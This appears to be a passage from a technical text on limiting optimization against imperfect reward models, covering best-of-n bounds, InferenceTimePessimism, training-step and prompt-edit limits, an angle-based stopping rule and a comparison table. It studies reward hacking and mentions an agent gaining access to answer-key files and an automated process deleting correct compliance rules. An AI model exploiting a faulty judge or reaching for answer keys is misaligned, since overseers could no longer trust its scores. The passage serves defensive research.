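Some limits on optimization can be applied without computing probabilities. The easiest to apply is a limit on n, the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling. It also limits the KL divergence from the base policy and the largest ratio between an output's probability under best-of-n sampling and its probability under the base policy.

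Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied how well n works as a limit on optimization when the reward model is imperfect. They again compare the result with any policy that has coverage coefficient C. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then apart from constants and logarithms, the shortfall in true reward is at most

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

The C/n part reflects the chance that a small sample contains no response as good as the other policy's. The other part grows with n because best-of-n can make the responses with the largest errors up to n times as likely. The table uses C = 10 and ε = 0.01.

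| n | Shortfall from too few candidates | Shortfall from reward model errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 |

In best-of-n, n controls both how widely the system searches and how heavily it relies on the reward model, so reducing one kind of shortfall increases the other. At the best n, the shortfall is proportional to the cube root of Cε², or 0.1 in this example. The best guarantee any method can have is proportional to the square root of Cε², or 0.03. The researchers prove that best-of-n can't reach this in general, whatever the choice of n. It can come close when the largest ratio for the comparison policy is small, but that ratio is usually much larger than C.

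Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two roles. It draws a batch of responses and uses their scores to calculate a threshold λ. It then draws more responses and accepts each one with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. This approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. The parameter β sets the strength of the penalty, and extra samples only make the approximation more accurate.

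With a suitable β, this method achieves the best possible rate. Performance can still decline somewhat as the number of samples grows, but never below a fixed floor. In a test on grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy did not decline this way. However, β is hard to choose because its ideal value depends on C and ε, and developers rarely know either.

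A limit on n also does not account for selection that happens elsewhere. Wahi points out that a developer may tune the selector's settings or rewrite the judge's prompt between calls. Information about what scores well then accumulates in the system, even though each answer comes from the same number of candidates.

### Counting training steps

Step counts are useful for comparing checkpoints from the same run but poor for comparing different runs, because changing the learning rate or batch size alters how far each step moves the policy. Limiting the number of steps doesn't limit the total change in the policy unless the size of each update is also limited, and even then many small updates can make a rare action common.

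Developers sometimes stop training when the proxy reward levels off. Wahi warns that true performance may already have begun to fall by then, so a sound stopping rule needs independent evidence of quality, which counting the steps since the proxy last improved doesn't provide.

### Limiting edits to a prompt

For systems that improve by rewriting their own instructions, developers can limit the length of the prompt, the number of edits or the number of examples added. These limits are easy to check, and people can read the changes. But the limits don't bound KL divergence, because one line can change a model's behavior completely.

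Edit limits also have loopholes. Wahi notes that a single edit can replace a large block of text, and that a limit on each round allows large changes over many rounds. Deletions can do damage too. In one incident Wahi reports, a corrupted label led an automated process to remove correct compliance rules from a prompt. An edit may also change more than the text. If it gives an agent access to files that contain the answer key, the number of words added is a poor measure of its effect.

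A length limit restricts how closely a prompt can fit the examples used to test it. Suppose an optimizer may append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000²⁰ possible additions, a number whose natural logarithm is about 230. If scores run from 0 to 1, a standard statistical bound gives 95% confidence that, for every possible addition, the average score on 1,000 random test cases is within 0.34 of the average on all such cases. With 100,000 test cases, the margin shrinks to 0.034. The length limit protects against memorizing the test cases but not against exploiting a faulty judge, because the same faults affect the scores on new cases.

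Wahi recommends recording the prompt's total length, its cumulative changes, the examples added to it and any evaluation material it reuses. Wahi also recommends measuring how much the system's behavior changes on a separate set of inputs, which again requires comparing it with the original policy.

### Stopping when the path bends

In 2023, Jacek Karwowski and colleagues proposed a geometric stopping rule in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Each occupancy measure is a point in space, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. The points that policies can reach form a shape with flat sides. Training moves the policy's point toward higher proxy reward until it meets a side. The point then has to slide along that side, so its path bends away from the proxy's direction.

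Let φ be the angle between the current step and the proxy's direction, and let θ be the largest plausible angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's. The step is certain to raise the true reward as long as

$$\varphi + \theta < 90^\circ$$

Training should stop when this no longer holds. If θ is 30 degrees, for example, training should stop once φ reaches 60 degrees, at which point each unit of movement gains half as much proxy reward as an unobstructed step would.

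The rule is cautious. Suppose θ is 30 degrees and a side of the shape forces training to move at 70 degrees to the proxy's direction. The true reward's direction could be 100 degrees from the path, so that continuing would lower the true reward, or only 40 degrees from it, so that continuing would raise the true reward at 77% of the fastest possible rate. The rule stops training in both cases.

The stopping rule is closely related to the bound from Laidlaw and colleagues. A correlation r is the cosine of an angle θ, so √(1 − r²) is sin θ. Their bound is positive when the proxy gain exceeds sin θ times the square root of χ², which measures distance from the base policy. The stopping rule applies a similar test to each training step, but measures angles and distances without weighting states by how often the base policy visits them.

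To use the rule, a developer needs a trustworthy value for θ, which the proxy alone can't provide. The developer also needs accurate occupancy measures, which are practical to calculate only in small environments.

### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it needs | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Both policies' probabilities for sampled responses | A ceiling on the gain in reward or error when tails are light | Rare acts can become common, and heavy tails remove the ceiling |
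| Chi-squared divergence | The same, with far more samples | Average error of at most √(Cε²) | Rewards with infinite variance, and estimates that miss rare responses |
| Chi-squared between occupancy measures | A second network to estimate ratios, and the correlation r | A lower bound on the gain in true reward | The bound may never rise above zero |
| Largest ratio | A method that caps it by design | No harm grows by more than the cap | Sampling can't verify it, and it blocks large useful changes |
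| Total variation | Both policies' probabilities for sampled responses | No act's probability rises by more than the limit | It permits acts that the base policy would never commit |
| Number of candidates | A count | Caps on the largest ratio and KL divergence | The best number is unknown, and errors grow beyond it |
| Training steps | A count | Nothing by itself | The effect of a step varies between runs |
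| Prompt edit limits | A comparison of two texts | A limit on memorizing test cases, if total length is capped | A short edit can transform behavior |
| Angle-based stopping | Occupancy measures and the largest plausible angle θ | Every step before stopping raises true reward | θ is usually unknown, and training may stop too early |
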